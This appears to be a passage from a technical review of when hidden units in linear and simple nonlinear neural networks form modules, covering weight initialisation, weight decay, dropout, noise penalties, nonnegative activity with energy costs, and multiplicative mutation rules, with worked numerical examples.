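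In a separate experiment, Jarvis and colleagues trained a nonlinear network with two hidden units to imitate a network with one. They set the starting outgoing weights to r cos θ and r sin θ, and varied θ from 0, where only one unit has a nonzero outgoing weight, to 45 degrees, where the two weights are equal. This angle affected specialisation more than the overall scale of the weights did, both for units that set negative sums to zero and for units with an S-shaped activation function. In the linear equations, with incoming weights near zero, the first unit's share is cos² θ, which falls from 1 to one half over the same range.

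### From one task to disentangled features

Jarvis and colleagues tested their idea on a larger network with a different goal, disentangled representation learning, in which each internal variable should capture one property of the data, such as an object's colour or size. They used the 3DShapes dataset to train a β-VAE, which compresses images into a few variables and reconstructs them. The β-VAE's encoder and decoder each had five fully connected layers. The researchers multiplied the usual starting weights of the encoder's earlier layers by a gain between 0.3 and 3, and those of its readout layer by the inverse of the gain. They ran each setting four times, with 20 epochs per run.

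To score disentanglement, they trained a classifier to predict each true property from the internal variables, using 10,000 training and 5,000 test points, and checked how far each variable mattered for only one property. Lower gains, which make the encoder output-heavy, gave better scores with very similar reconstruction errors. In their examples, a variable from a network with a gain of 0.3 controlled one property of the image, while one from a network with a gain of 2 mixed several.

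This result is encouraging but only loosely connected to the two-unit theory. The theory predicts that one unit will take over when its imbalance exceeds another's, whereas the gain rescales whole layers. Disentanglement also requires different variables to represent different properties, not just one unit to take over. And the networks used nonlinear units and the Adam optimiser, both of which can favour individual units even without imbalance.

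Another of their experiments came closer to measuring inactivity in units. They trained an autoencoder with 2,048 nonlinear hidden units to reproduce the 16 internal variables of a network trained on handwritten digits. As they made the starting weights more output-heavy, each hidden unit responded to fewer images on average, even though the training objective contained no penalty on activity. When they added such a penalty, the imbalance made no difference. Units that respond to fewer images could form modules, but they could also respond to unrelated sets of images.

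### What random starts select

Some starting weights lead one unit to carry nearly all of a mode, but with random starts this becomes much rarer as the number of hidden units grows. In a linear network with one output and small Gaussian starting weights of equal variance in both layers, the shared transformation makes each unit's final share of the mode proportional to its starting value of (g + h)². One unit ends up with at least 99 per cent of the mode in about one run in eight when there are two hidden units, and in about three runs in a billion when there are ten.

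On a task with several modes, each unit's share of mode k depends on how far its starting weights lie along v_k and u_k. With Gaussian weights and a wide layer, these amounts are nearly independent across modes. A unit with a large share of a strong mode is therefore about as likely as any other to have a large share of a weak one, so the units don't form groups by mode.

The same rule applies when the outgoing weights start large and the incoming weights start near zero. Each unit then develops incoming weights that match the outputs it already drives. When half the units initially drive only output 1 and the other half only output 2, training on diag(3,1) produces two clean modules. When the outgoing weights are Gaussian, each unit drives a random mix of the outputs and develops a matching mix of inputs.

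Some random starts are less neutral than a Gaussian one. Suppose that each weight in a wide network for diag(3,1) has a 95 per cent chance of starting at exactly zero. Of the units with any nonzero weight, more than nine in ten then have only one, which connects them to a single input or a single output. During training, these units come to serve mainly the link between that input or output and its counterpart, so the layer develops two groups. The sparse start had already separated these groups at random before the first training step.

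## How weight penalties and noise change the hidden units

Plain gradient descent creates no groups of units that the starting weights didn't already contain. Researchers often also penalise large weights or add random noise to the hidden activity. Noise acts like a penalty too, because on average it adds an error that depends on the weights. For each penalty, we can ask whether it changes when we rotate the hidden layer and, if so, whether the rotation that minimises it makes the hidden units modular.

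### The cost of each rotation

Suppose that each hidden activity h_i receives independent noise with mean zero. The noise reaches the output through the unit's outgoing weights c_i, so it raises the expected loss by its variance multiplied by ‖c_i‖², the sum of the squares of those weights. Qian and colleagues let the variance grow with the activity, as σ²|h_i|^α. The expected increase in loss is then

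σ² × the sum over units of ‖c_i‖² × (the average of |h_i|^α).

With α = 0, the noise is additive and its size is fixed. With α = 1, it resembles Poisson noise, whose variance is proportional to the activity, which is roughly true of some real neurons. With α = 2, it is multiplicative, so its standard deviation is proportional to the activity.

For additive noise, the cost is σ² times the sum of the squared entries of W2, which no rotation changes. For multiplicative noise and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, the average of h_i² is ‖w_i‖², where w_i holds the unit's incoming weights. The cost is then proportional to

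the sum over units of ‖w_i‖² ‖c_i‖².

A rotation can transfer weight from one unit to another, which changes the sum. In the private network for diag(3,1), the squared lengths are both 3 for unit 1 and both 1 for unit 2, so the sum is 3 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 10. In the mixed network, all the squared lengths are 2, so the sum is 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 8. At a rotation angle θ, the sum is 8 + 2cos²(2θ), which is largest for the private network and smallest for the 45-degree mixture.

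An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, has the opposite effect. The penalty is 2 × (1.73 + 1) = 5.46 for the private network and 4 × (1.22 + 0.71) = 7.73 for the mixed network. The next table compares these values with others, with σ set to 1. Its rows use different units, so values can be compared only within a row.

| Penalty or noise | Private units | Mixed units | Cheapest rotation |
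|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (L2) | 8 | 8 | All equal |
| Additive noise | 4 | 4 | All equal |
| Multiplicative noise | 10 | 8 | 45 degrees |
| Poisson noise, Gaussian inputs | 4.9 | 4.5 | 45 degrees |
| Poisson noise, one input active at a time | 6.2 | 7.7 | Private |
| Absolute weights (L1) | 5.5 | 7.7 | Private |

A network can reduce the costs of both additive and Poisson noise by enlarging its incoming weights and shrinking its outgoing ones, so the table's rows for these costs compare networks with balanced weights.

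### Weight decay selects modes

A penalty on squared weights shrinks every unit's weights in the same proportion, so the whole layer still undergoes one shared transformation and can't split into groups. It also makes the difference W1 W1^T − W2^T W2 decay exponentially instead of staying constant.

Weight decay does determine which singular modes the network learns. Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, studied a deep linear network whose loss includes β times the sum of the squared weights. With one hidden layer, a mode of strength s that the network reproduces with strength p has a cost of

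(s − p)² + 2βp.

The minimum is at p = s − β if β is below s, and at p = 0 otherwise. In the running example, a network with β above 3 learns nothing. As β falls below 3, the strong link appears and grows smoothly, and the weak link follows once β falls below 1. Ladewig and colleagues describe this as a cascade of phase transitions, one for each mode.

In deeper networks, the modes appear in jumps. With three weight matrices, the second term of the cost becomes 3βp^(2/3), which rises very steeply from zero. As β falls, the best value of p therefore jumps from 0 to s/2 at β = (s/2)^(4/3), which is 1.72 for the strong link and 0.40 for the weak one. p = 0 remains a local minimum when β is below this threshold, so a network can stay there even though learning the link would lower its total cost.

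Ladewig and colleagues also count the free dimensions each new mode has for spreading over the hidden layer. In a layer of 100 units, the first mode's pattern can be any vector of length one, which leaves 99 free dimensions. The second must also be at right angles to the first, which adds 98 more. Reducing the weight decay therefore adds both modes to the network and ways to spread them over the units.

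Ersoy and colleagues compared this cascade with the loss of modes as the data become noisier. A uniform penalty removes the modes in the same order as noise does, but unequal penalty weights can remove them in a different order.

### Dropout evens out the units

Dropout is a simple form of multiplicative noise if, whenever it silences some units, it also scales up the activity of the rest to keep the average unchanged. Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, showed that, for a linear network with one hidden layer and uncorrelated inputs of variance one, this adds exactly

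λ × the sum over units of ‖w_i‖² ‖c_i‖²

to the expected loss, where λ is the probability of being silent divided by the probability of being active. If each unit is silent half the time, λ is 1. The private network then has an expected loss of 10, the same as a network that always outputs zero, and the mixed network has an expected loss of 8.

Mianjy and colleagues proved that at every global optimum, the product ‖w_i‖‖c_i‖ is the same for all units. They call such a network equalised. The sum of these products can't be less than the sum of the mode strengths, and for a fixed sum, the squares add up to the least when all the products are equal. The lowest possible penalty for a given map is therefore

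λ × (the sum of the mode strengths)² / (the number of hidden units).

For diag(3,1) and two hidden units this is 16/2 = 8 when λ is 1, which the mixed network achieves.

The proof also requires a rotation that reaches this bound. When the weights are balanced, a hidden direction with equal components along all the eigenvectors of W1 W1^T has a squared weight equal to the average of the eigenvalues. A rotation that aligns one unit with this direction gives that unit an average share of the weight, and the same step applies to the remaining units.

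Dropout also weakens the map the network learns. With two hidden units and 10 per cent dropout, the best strengths for the running example are 2.8 and 0.8. With 50 per cent dropout they are 2 and 0, so the weak link disappears. The loss is much smaller in a wide layer. With 100 units, 50 per cent dropout weakens each link by only about 0.04.

With four hidden units, the lowest multiplicative-noise penalty for the exact map is 16/4 = 4. A modular network reaches this minimum if three units each carry a third of the strong link and the fourth carries the weak link, because every unit then contributes 1. Giving two units to each link would raise the penalty to 5, because the units for the strong link would have larger weights. To reach the minimum, a modular network must therefore assign units to each link in proportion to its strength.

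Even then, dropout does not favour the modular network over all others. One of the three strong-link units has weights of the same length as the weak-link unit's. Rotating these two units together mixes their functions without changing any lengths, so the cost stays at 4. Two scaled-down copies of each mixed unit also have a cost of 4.

In a layer of 100 units, the dropout penalty is lowest, at 0.16, when 75 units serve the strong link and 25 serve the weak one. An even split has a penalty of 0.20, and randomly rotated layers average about 0.35. Dropout therefore gives a modular layer a lower penalty than a typical random one, but only because the random units differ in size. Many non-modular layers also reach 0.16. Dropout removes 99 of the 197 free dimensions in a layer with two modes, leaving 98.

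Mianjy and colleagues checked that training reaches such solutions. They trained linear networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and either 20 or 80 hidden units, and averaged each result over 50 runs. The variance of ‖w_i‖‖c_i‖ across the units fell steadily towards zero, and it fell faster with stronger dropout. This happens because the penalty shrinks a unit's incoming weights at a rate proportional to ‖c_i‖², so the most influential units shrink fastest. The units therefore no longer share one transformation, so dropout can reorganise a layer in a way that weight decay can't.

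Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extended the theory to several hidden layers, where the penalty includes terms for paths that pass through noisy units in more than one layer. The penalty is at least a constant times the square of the sum of the mode strengths, and the constant depends on the dropout rate and the layer widths. Mianjy and Arora characterised the optimum completely when the strongest mode exceeds the second by a large enough margin. Their formula implies that dropout shrinks all the other modes to zero exactly when the margin is this large. The result therefore covers only networks that keep a single mode, which cannot have separate modules for different functions.

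### One unit or a group

Besides differing by rotation, solutions can differ in whether a link runs through one unit or through a group of units with the same role. The table below gives the penalty for a link of strength s when m private, balanced units share it equally.

| Penalty or noise | Cost with m units | Strong link, one unit | Strong link, three units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared weights (L2) | 2s | 6 | 6 |
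| Multiplicative noise | s²/m | 9 | 3 |
| Poisson noise, one input active at a time | s^1.5/√m | 5.2 | 3 |
| Absolute weights (L1) | 2√(ms) | 3.5 | 6 |

Multiplicative noise causes less error when more units share a link, because the units' independent errors partly average out. This may help explain Lange and colleagues' finding that dropout produced near-copies of units in digit classifiers, although those networks were nonlinear.

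The L1 penalty rises as more units share a link. With four hidden units, the penalty is 7.73 if each of the two links has a pair of private units, but only 5.46 if each link has one private unit and the other two units are silent. No exact solution of any width has a penalty below 5.46. Gradient descent on this penalty shrinks every nonzero weight at the same speed, however small the weight is. The weights of units that contribute little to a link can therefore fall to zero while the larger contributors make up the difference.

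The L1 solution for diag(3,1) is modular in its wiring, since each link has its own path, but it has no groups of similar units for Q to detect.

On tasks whose inputs and outputs do not separate, L1 may produce neither modules nor one unit per singular mode. For the map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), the L1 penalty is 7.73 with one unit per mode and 6.93 with one unit per input. It is lower still, at 6.69, when one unit handles most of the map, using both inputs and both outputs, and a second unit adds the missing 1.5 to the link from input 2 to output 2. The L1 penalty depends on the input and output coordinates as well as the hidden ones, so it favours few connections, regardless of their function. The penalty from multiplicative noise depends only on the lengths of the weight vectors, and is the same for this map as for diag(3,1).

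### When noise produces modules

Qian and colleagues first trained nonlinear networks with three hidden layers of 32 units on four inputs, each drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. Each output was a different random nonlinear function of one input. The hidden units left positive sums unchanged and multiplied negative ones by 0.1. Each unit also received noise with σ = 0.1.

With additive noise, the networks learned the task without developing modular structure. With Poisson or multiplicative noise, the graph Laplacian showed four clusters of units, one for each function. In a separate test on smaller networks, stronger multiplicative noise made the clusters clearer but increased the error on the task.

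As a control, Qian and colleagues trained a linear network without biases to copy four inputs to four outputs under multiplicative noise. Its connections stayed dense and non-modular. They concluded that nonlinearity and biases are probably essential for modules to emerge.

The cost formula explains this result for a linear network with one hidden layer. All four links have a strength of 1, so with 32 hidden units the lowest possible cost is 4²/32 = 0.5. Giving eight units to each input achieves this, but so does every balanced rotation in which all units have weights of the same length. A densely connected network can therefore reach the lowest cost without becoming modular. The control tested a case in which noise favours neither modular nor mixed units, whereas with unequal strengths and one unit per link, noise would favour mixing.

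Poisson noise can have a different effect because the average of |h_i| depends on which inputs occur together. If the training data are one-hot, meaning that only one input is nonzero in each example, the activity of a unit is just its weight from that input. Summing over the examples gives a cost of

the sum over units of ‖c_i‖² × (the sum of the absolute values of w_i).

Qian and colleagues call this the L12 penalty, since it combines absolute incoming weights with squared outgoing ones. The absolute values raise the penalty when a unit responds to several inputs, while the squares lower it when many units share a link. In the running example with four hidden units, the modular network with three units for the strong link and one for the weak link has an L12 penalty of 4. A network with two scaled-down copies of each mixed unit has a penalty of 5.46, even though multiplicative noise does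 not distinguish between the two networks.

They tested the prediction on a linear network with one hidden layer of 32 units, again copying four inputs to four outputs.

| Training condition | Incoming connections of the hidden layer |
|---|---|
| Poisson noise and one-hot inputs | Modular, with all units active |
| L12 penalty, no noise, inputs not sparse | Modular, with all units active |
| L1 penalty, no noise, inputs not sparse | Sparse, not modular |
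| L2 penalty, no noise, inputs not sparse | Dense, not modular |

This is the clearest evidence that a linear network can develop groups of units without any groups in its wiring or starting weights. It also fits how each penalty changes when several units share a link. The L1 penalty is 8 with four active units, one per input, and 28 silent ones, but 22.6 with eight units per input. For balanced weights, the L12 penalty is 4 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so L12 favours the full groups. Minimising the L1 penalty would still give each input its own path, so whether the result counts as modular depends partly on whether a single unit can be a module.

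The success with Poisson noise also depends on the data. With one-hot data, only one input is active at a time. When the inputs are Gaussian, and so all active at once, the same noise penalises the private network for diag(3,1) more than the mixed one. The L12 penalty doesn't need one-hot data, but its absolute values single out individual inputs in a similar way.

Neither penalty has a minimum among the exact solutions. Doubling all the incoming weights and halving all the outgoing ones halves both penalties without changing the map, and this can be repeated indefinitely. A modular result may therefore depend on when training stops, or on a further penalty that limits the incoming weights.

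For deeper nonlinear networks, Qian and colleagues used a penalty that multiplies each unit's squared activity by its squared outgoing weights. This penalty produced modules even without noise, though much less clearly with units whose response levels off at high activity. Dropout of 5 per cent also produced modules. When the task required the network to mix two of the inputs first, the first hidden layer had three clusters and the later layers had four. The number of examples required for modules to appear grew exponentially with the number of functions.

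### Penalising each unit differently

The penalties so far treat all the hidden units alike, but giving each unit its own squared-weight penalty also breaks the rotation symmetry. Suppose the penalty strength is 0.01 for unit 1 and 0.02 for unit 2 in the running example. If unit 1 carries only the strong link and unit 2 only the weak one, the total penalty is 2 × (0.01 × 3 + 0.02 × 1) = 0.10. The total is 0.12 for the mixed network and 0.14 if unit 1 carries only the weak link and unit 2 only the strong one.

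*Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (Bao, Lucas and colleagues, 2020) analyses this method in linear autoencoders, which compress their inputs into a few hidden units and reconstruct them. The modes of an autoencoder are the principal components of the data, the directions in which the data vary most. If the components have distinct variances and the penalties are unequal but not too large, each hidden unit carries one component at the global minimum, and the units with the lowest penalties carry the strongest components. Bao and colleagues proved this by rotating pairs of units and showing that the loss varies as a cosine of the rotation angle. They also showed that every local minimum is global.

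This method assigns individual units to modes but does not create groups. Giving half of a wide layer a lower penalty would not produce two modules either, because both modes would fit into that half and could mix freely there.

Nested dropout also treats the units differently. It puts them in a fixed order, picks a random cut-off at each training step and switches off every unit after the cut-off. Suppose, in the running example, that unit 1 is always active and unit 2 is active half the time, with no rescaling. The expected loss is 0.5 if unit 1 carries the strong link, 2 in the mixed network and 4.5 if unit 1 carries the weak link. The mixed network has the lowest expected loss of any rotation under ordinary dropout, but under nested dropout its loss is four times that of the best private rotation. *Learning Ordered Representations with Nested Dropout* (2014) proves that an autoencoder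 trained this way has a unique solution, the principal components in order of strength, if its weight vectors must also have length one and be at right angles to each other.

Bao and colleagues found that gradient descent reaches these solutions very slowly. It quickly learns the map, then moves along a narrow, almost flat valley towards the best rotation. In the example with penalties of 0.01 and 0.02, the loss starts near 10, but the best and worst rotations differ in loss by only 0.04. Judging from the loss, training would appear finished long before the units reach their final roles.

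The larger the ratio of the steepest to the shallowest curvature at the minimum, the slower this final stage is. For a version of nested dropout that uses the average loss over all cut-offs, Bao and colleagues proved that this ratio grows at least as fast as the square of the number of hidden units. With 20 units, the ratio exceeds 2,800 even for the best choice of cut-off probabilities.

In autoencoders with 20 hidden units trained on handwritten digits, a uniform weight penalty failed to align the units with the principal components. Unequal penalties aligned them slowly under gradient descent with momentum, and faster under the optimiser Adam. On artificial data with 1,000 inputs, both unequal penalties and the averaged form of nested dropout failed to align large hidden layers within 50,000 passes through the data, even with Adam.

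Bao and colleagues therefore changed the update rule instead of the loss. At each step, their rule also rotates the hidden layer slightly to reduce the correlations between units. To first order in the step size, this rotation leaves the output unchanged, so it does not interfere with learning the map. The rule aligned the units much faster than either penalty did under gradient descent with momentum, and it worked better with large hidden layers.

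## Nonnegative activity and the cost of firing

The penalties in the previous section allowed hidden activity to be positive or negative. A biological neuron can't fire at a negative rate, and firing uses energy. When researchers impose both restrictions on a linear network, rotations of the hidden layer no longer all have the same penalty, and whether the best rotation has private units depends on which input values occur together.

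### A linear network with a floor on its activity

Dorrell and colleagues, who call a representation modular only if each unit depends on at most one underlying variable, studied an autoencoder whose inputs are those variables. They call the variables sources. If s is the vector of sources and z the hidden activity, the network must satisfy

z = W1 s + b1, s = W2 z + b2, and z ≥ 0 for every example.

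The vectors b1 and b2 are biases, constants added to each sum. Among all the networks that reproduce the sources exactly, the best one minimises

(the average of ‖z‖²) + λ(‖W1‖² + ‖W2‖²).

The first term is the cost of firing and the second is the cost of the weights.

This network is still linear in that each unit's activity is a weighted sum plus a constant, with no function applied afterwards. The output bias cancels the effect of the hidden bias, so the overall map is also linear. W1 and b1 must keep the activity nonnegative only on the given data, so an input outside the range of that data could push a unit below zero.

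### Why mixed units need larger biases

Suppose each input in the running example is independently −1 or 1 with equal probability. The lowest weighted sum for a unit with incoming weights (w1, w2) is then −(|w1| + |w2|), so the unit's bias must be at least |w1| + |w2| to keep its activity nonnegative. Its average squared activity is the variance of its activity plus the square of its bias.

The private units need biases of 1.73 and 1, which gives a firing cost of (3 + 3) + (1 + 1) = 8. The two mixed units each need a bias of 1.93, which gives a total firing cost of 2 × (2 + 3.73) = 11.5. At a rotation angle θ, the cost is 8 + 3.46|sin 2θ|, which is lowest when the units are private. Without the nonnegativity constraint, the biases could be zero and the firing cost would be 4 at every angle. The weight cost still does not depend on the angle.

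In the private network, the four possible activity patterns form a rectangle with one corner at the origin and two sides along the axes. Rotating the hidden layer tilts the rectangle, which makes some activities negative. To keep them nonnegative, the biases must shift the whole rectangle away from the origin, so the units fire more on average.

Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, proved a general version for independent sources. Let every source have mean zero, variance σ² and a range from −a to a, and let M_jk be the weight from source k to unit j. If the total variance of the hidden activity is fixed at C, the lowest possible firing cost is

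(1 + a²/σ²) C + a² Σ |M_jk| |M_jl|, where the sum runs over units j and ordered pairs of different sources k and l.

The first term is constant. The second is zero only if no unit receives weights from two sources, so every optimal network has pure units.

They also trained linear networks with one hidden layer of 188 units. The inputs were a rotated mixture of six independent sources, and the six targets were random linear combinations of the inputs. With penalties on negative activity, squared activity and squared weights, the hidden layer developed a separate sub-network for each source. Leaving out any one of the three penalties produced mixed units. Every source affected every output, so the modules reflected the distribution of the sources and not a block structure in the target map.

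Penalties on absolute activity or absolute weights did not have this effect. The weight penalty may have failed because the inputs were already mixtures of sources, so a network with few connections would not have had one source per unit.

The costs do not determine how many units each source gets. Whittington and colleagues point out that four copies of a unit, each with half the activity and half the outgoing weights, have the same total cost as the original. The optimum can therefore have one unit per source or a large group for each. Multiplicative noise favours groups, while an L1 penalty on the weights favours single units.

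### The range condition

Independence matters in this argument only because it ensures that the sources sometimes reach their lowest values together. Dorrell and colleagues replaced independence with a necessary and sufficient condition that applies to any finite dataset.

First subtract each source's mean. Then reverse the sign of any source whose lowest value is further from zero than its highest, because a unit can encode a source in either direction and the shorter tail needs the smaller bias. The optimum is modular if and only if every weight vector w with at least two nonzero entries satisfies

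(min w·s)² + the sum over j ≠ k of w_j w_k cov(s_j, s_k) > the sum over j of (w_j min s_j)².

Each minimum is over the examples, and cov is the covariance. The left side minus the right side is how much more the firing of one unit with weights w costs than that of a set of pure units carrying the same weights separately. λ does not appear because, for a given strength of encoding, the cost of the weights is lowest when different sources produce perpendicular patterns of hidden activity, as they always do with pure units.

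If two sources each take the value −1 or 1 and all four combinations are equally common, their covariance is zero and both minima are −1. The condition then becomes (|w1| + |w2|)² > w1² + w2². When both weights are nonzero, this holds and the optimum is modular.

Deleting the combination (−1, −1) makes both means 1/3. After centring, each source ranges from −4/3 to 2/3, so both signs must be reversed. The three data points become (−2/3, −2/3), (−2/3, 4/3) and (4/3, −2/3), with a covariance of −4/9. For w = (−1, −1), the lowest value of w·s is −2/3. The left side of the condition is 4/9 − 8/9 = −4/9 and the right side is 4/9 + 4/9 = 8/9, so the condition fails and the optimum is mixed.

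The activities show where the saving comes from. The table uses the sources' original values, and the last column is for the unit with w = (−1, −1).

| Sources | Pure unit, 1 − s1 | Pure unit, 1 − s2 | Mixed unit, s1 + s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| (1, −1) | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Each unit has an average squared activity of 4/3, so the mixed unit carries weights from both sources with no more activity than one pure unit. If the fourth combination were present, the mixed unit would need an extra bias of 2, and its average squared activity would be 6, compared with 4 for the two pure units together.

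The proof keeps both pure units, because the network must still reproduce the two sources separately and a single mixed unit cannot do that. It adds a mixed unit with a very small activity ε and weakens the pure units slightly to compensate. This reduces the firing cost in proportion to ε², while the weight cost rises only in proportion to ε⁴, so a small enough ε always lowers the total cost.

For these three data points, we can work out the whole optimum. With three or more hidden units, each active unit responds to exactly one point, as in the table. When λ is 1, the pure units reach an activity of 1.52 and the mixed unit 0.63. In a wider layer, several units could respond to the same data point, forming three clean unit-level modules, even though the result is mixed by the theorem's definition. Failing the range condition therefore does not restore the freedom to rotate.

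### An ellipse inside the data

Dorrell and colleagues also state the condition geometrically. Let F be the matrix with (min s_j)² on its diagonal and −cov(s_j, s_k) elsewhere. When F is positive definite, the points y with y^T F^-1 y = 1 form an ellipse (an ellipsoid if there are more than two sources). The optimum is modular if this ellipse lies inside the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape containing every data point. *Convex Efficient Coding* (Dorrell, Latham and Whittington, 2026) adds that the ellipse and the hull may touch only along the source axes.

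With all four combinations of −1 and 1, the hull is a square and the ellipse is a circle of radius 1 that touches each side at its midpoint. After the deletion, F is no longer positive definite, and the ellipse collapses to a line segment from (−2/3, −2/3) to (2/3, 2/3), whose upper end lies outside the triangle formed by the three data points.

The ellipse extends |min s_j| in both directions along each source axis, and every source's maximum is at least that far from zero, so the ellipse always fits inside the full box of possible values. If the data include every corner of the box, the hull is the whole box and the optimum is modular. This is the corner corollary, and it holds however strongly the sources are correlated. For instance, if the four combinations have frequencies of 45, 5, 5 and 45 per cent, the correlation is 0.8, and the best network still has pure units.

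Dorrell and colleagues state the corollary for pairs of sources, but with three or more sources, it is not enough for each pair to have every corner. Suppose three sources have values of −1 or 1 and their product is always 1. The sources are pairwise independent, so every pair shows all four combinations. But a unit that responds to the sum of all three needs a bias of only 1 and has a firing cost of 4, while three pure units have a total firing cost of 6, so the optimum is mixed.

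The optimum can also be modular when corners are missing. If the sources fill a square evenly, we can cut the same triangle off all four corners without changing the means, the covariance or the circle. The optimum stays modular until the cuts have removed 17 per cent of the square's area, leaving a regular octagon, although the sources become statistically dependent well before that point.

### Testing range against dependence

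Dorrell and colleagues checked the theorem on linear autoencoders by building a dataset in which one data point was critical. Every unit's weight vector lay along a source axis when that point was present. Without it, the hull no longer enclosed the ellipse and the optimal network had mixed units.

They then generated many datasets and found the optimal representation for each. They measured mixing as the largest angle between any unit's weight vector and its nearest source axis. The inequalities correctly predicted which datasets gave an angle of zero, and the size of the violation predicted the degree of mixing well. A standard measure of statistical dependence between the sources did not predict which representations were modular.

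Linear recurrent networks, which feed their hidden activity back through a weight matrix at every time step, gave similar results. Dorrell and colleagues required such networks to produce two cosine waves. If one wave has twice the frequency of the other, the faster wave peaks whenever the slower one is at its lowest, so the two are never at their lowest together. They proved that the optimal units mix the waves when one frequency is a whole-number multiple of the other, and separate them when the ratio is irrational. The proof assumes a large penalty on the recurrent weights and a task that runs forever.

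Dorrell and colleagues also used linear recurrent networks to model a disagreement between two experiments on grid cells, neurons that fire at regularly spaced positions as an animal moves around. Rewards distorted the cells' spatial pattern in one experiment, where the possible reward sites stayed fixed for the day, but not in the other, where the animals also searched for randomly placed rewards. The networks had to output both position and displacement from a reward. As they increased the share of simulated rooms with fixed reward sites, position and reward became more dependent on each other, but separate units continued to represent them. Units that represented both appeared only when every room had fixed sites, so some combinations of position and reward never occurred.

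The what-where task tests the same idea in a nonlinear network. Each image had 81 pixels with one switched on. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel ("where") and the pixel's position within that region ("what"), each as a number from 1 to 9. It had 25 hidden units that set negative sums to zero, and the loss included penalties on squared weights and squared activity. When all combinations were equally common, the hidden layer split into one population for "what" and another for "where". Networks without nonnegativity and the energy penalties also learned the task, but their units responded to both variables. (A later section takes up nonnegative units trained without energy costs.)

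Removing one combination from a corner of the what-where data left the modules intact, but removing more of that corner produced mixed units. Dorrell and colleagues could, however, remove combinations all along the diagonals, including one at each corner, without forcing the units to mix. For the same amount of shared information between the two variables, correlating them by repeating some examples also caused less mixing than cutting a corner.

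### When sources overlap in the output

When an autoencoder receives the sources directly, its target map is the identity matrix, so each source has its own output. The results change if different sources push the outputs in similar directions. Whittington and colleagues proved that a network trained to predict mixtures of independent sources still has pure units at its optimum, but their proof requires the sources to affect the outputs in mutually perpendicular directions and with equal strength. For other mixtures, they suggested that pure units would be optimal if the penalty on the outgoing weights was small.

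The map with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) is a counterexample. Suppose the two inputs are independent, each is −1 or 1, and the penalty is on squared activity and squared outgoing weights. If we start from the best network with pure units and make the hidden patterns of the two inputs overlap slightly, the firing cost rises by 2 and the weight cost falls by 3.2 for each unit of overlap, measured as the dot product of the two patterns. These numbers do not depend on the size of the penalty, because a smaller penalty leads to weaker hidden activity and larger outgoing weights. The optimum is therefore mixed even though the inputs are independent and every corner is present.

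Dorrell, Latham and Whittington derived the exact condition for autoencoders whose inputs and outputs are both linear mixtures of the sources. They replaced F with a matrix that also depends on the mixing and on λ, which reshapes the ellipse. In their examples, overlap between the sources made some networks mix sources they would otherwise have separated, and made the optimum modular in others where it would otherwise have been mixed.

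They also asked when nonnegativity fixes the individual units, whatever the sources are. Rotating the full activity, including the biases, leaves the firing cost unchanged, so the units can change if some rotation keeps all activity nonnegative. Two units that respond to well-separated positions along a line allow no such rotation except swapping the units. If their preferred positions are close enough that the responses overlap, a rotation can turn the responses into two different curves.

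### The optimum and what training finds

The theorems describe the network with the lowest total cost, which may be hard to find. In the example with three data points and λ = 1, the total cost is 6.05 at the optimum and 6.11 for the best network with only pure units. Gradient descent could take a long time to close this gap of 1 per cent, as it did with the unequal weight penalties in the previous section. Dorrell, Latham and Whittington showed that with more hidden units than examples, the problem is convex in the table of similarities between hidden patterns, so any locally optimal table is globally optimal. But gradient descent changes the weights, not this table, and checking whether a table can come from nonnegative activity is computationally intractable in general.

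When reconstruction must be perfect, even a very rare example can change the optimum. The optimum is modular if the combination (−1, −1) occurs just once in a million examples, but mixed if it never occurs. Real networks are allowed some error. Dorrell and colleagues trained networks on the four corners of a square, one of which had a probability of 1 per cent. The units were pure when errors were penalised heavily, but when the penalty was smaller, the network reproduced the rare corner poorly and mixed the sources.

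The choice of sources matters too, because the theorem takes them as given. Suppose the two sources are independent and each equals −1 or 1, and a researcher uses the sources' sum and difference to describe the same data. The optimal network is the same, but each unit now depends on both the sum and the difference, so it counts as mixed.

Finally, the optimum is the best only among linear networks. Whittington and colleagues' original theorem about mixtures omitted this restriction, and their corrected version includes a counterexample that shows why it is needed. In the counterexample, two independent sources are uniform between −1 and 1, and four units respond to the positive and negative parts of their scaled sum and difference. Each unit sets negative values to zero, so none needs a bias. Every unit is mixed, yet the firing cost is 2/3, half that of the best linear network with the same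 outgoing weight cost. Four units that respond to the positive and negative parts of the sources themselves would have the same firing cost, so pure units have no advantage in this case.

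## Update rules that scale each weight separately

Penalties, noise and limits on activity can single out hidden units because rotating the hidden layer changes the loss. The rule that updates the weights can also single out units, even when rotation leaves the loss unchanged. Friedlander and colleagues showed this with simulated evolution, which uses random mutation and selection instead of gradients.

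### Adding and multiplying

Their two matrices A and B correspond to W2 and W1, and fitness depends only on how close AB is to G, with no reward for small weights or few connections. In the simulations described earlier, they used sum-rule mutations, which add a random number to a matrix entry. They also tested product-rule mutations, which multiply the entry by a random number, usually with a mean of one.

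Friedlander and colleagues consider multiplication more realistic for biology. Mutations change the binding energy between molecules, and these changes roughly add up. Binding strength depends exponentially on this energy, so the effects on strength multiply.

With four inputs, four hidden units and four outputs, both rules reached high fitness on a goal of twice the identity matrix, but only the product rule gave modular matrices. Each matrix had one large entry in each row and column, so each hidden unit linked one input to one output. When the goal G consisted of two dense 2-by-2 blocks, the product rule gave A and B the same two blocks, and two hidden units served each block.

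### Why small weights stay small

Friedlander and colleagues explain the difference with a problem that has two weights, x and y, and a fitness of −(x + y − 1)². Every point on the line x + y = 1 is equally fit. Under the sum rule, the population reaches this line and spreads out along it. Under the product rule, it gathers near (1, 0) and (0, 1), where one weight is almost zero.

Suppose each mutation multiplies a weight by a number with mean one and standard deviation 0.1. At (x, y) = (0.5, 0.5), a typical mutation changes a weight by 0.05. At (0.01, 0.99), a typical mutation changes x by only 0.001, so x needs many favourable mutations to become large again. A typical mutation of y changes the sum by about 0.1. Because x is too small to offset that change, selection tends to remove the mutation.

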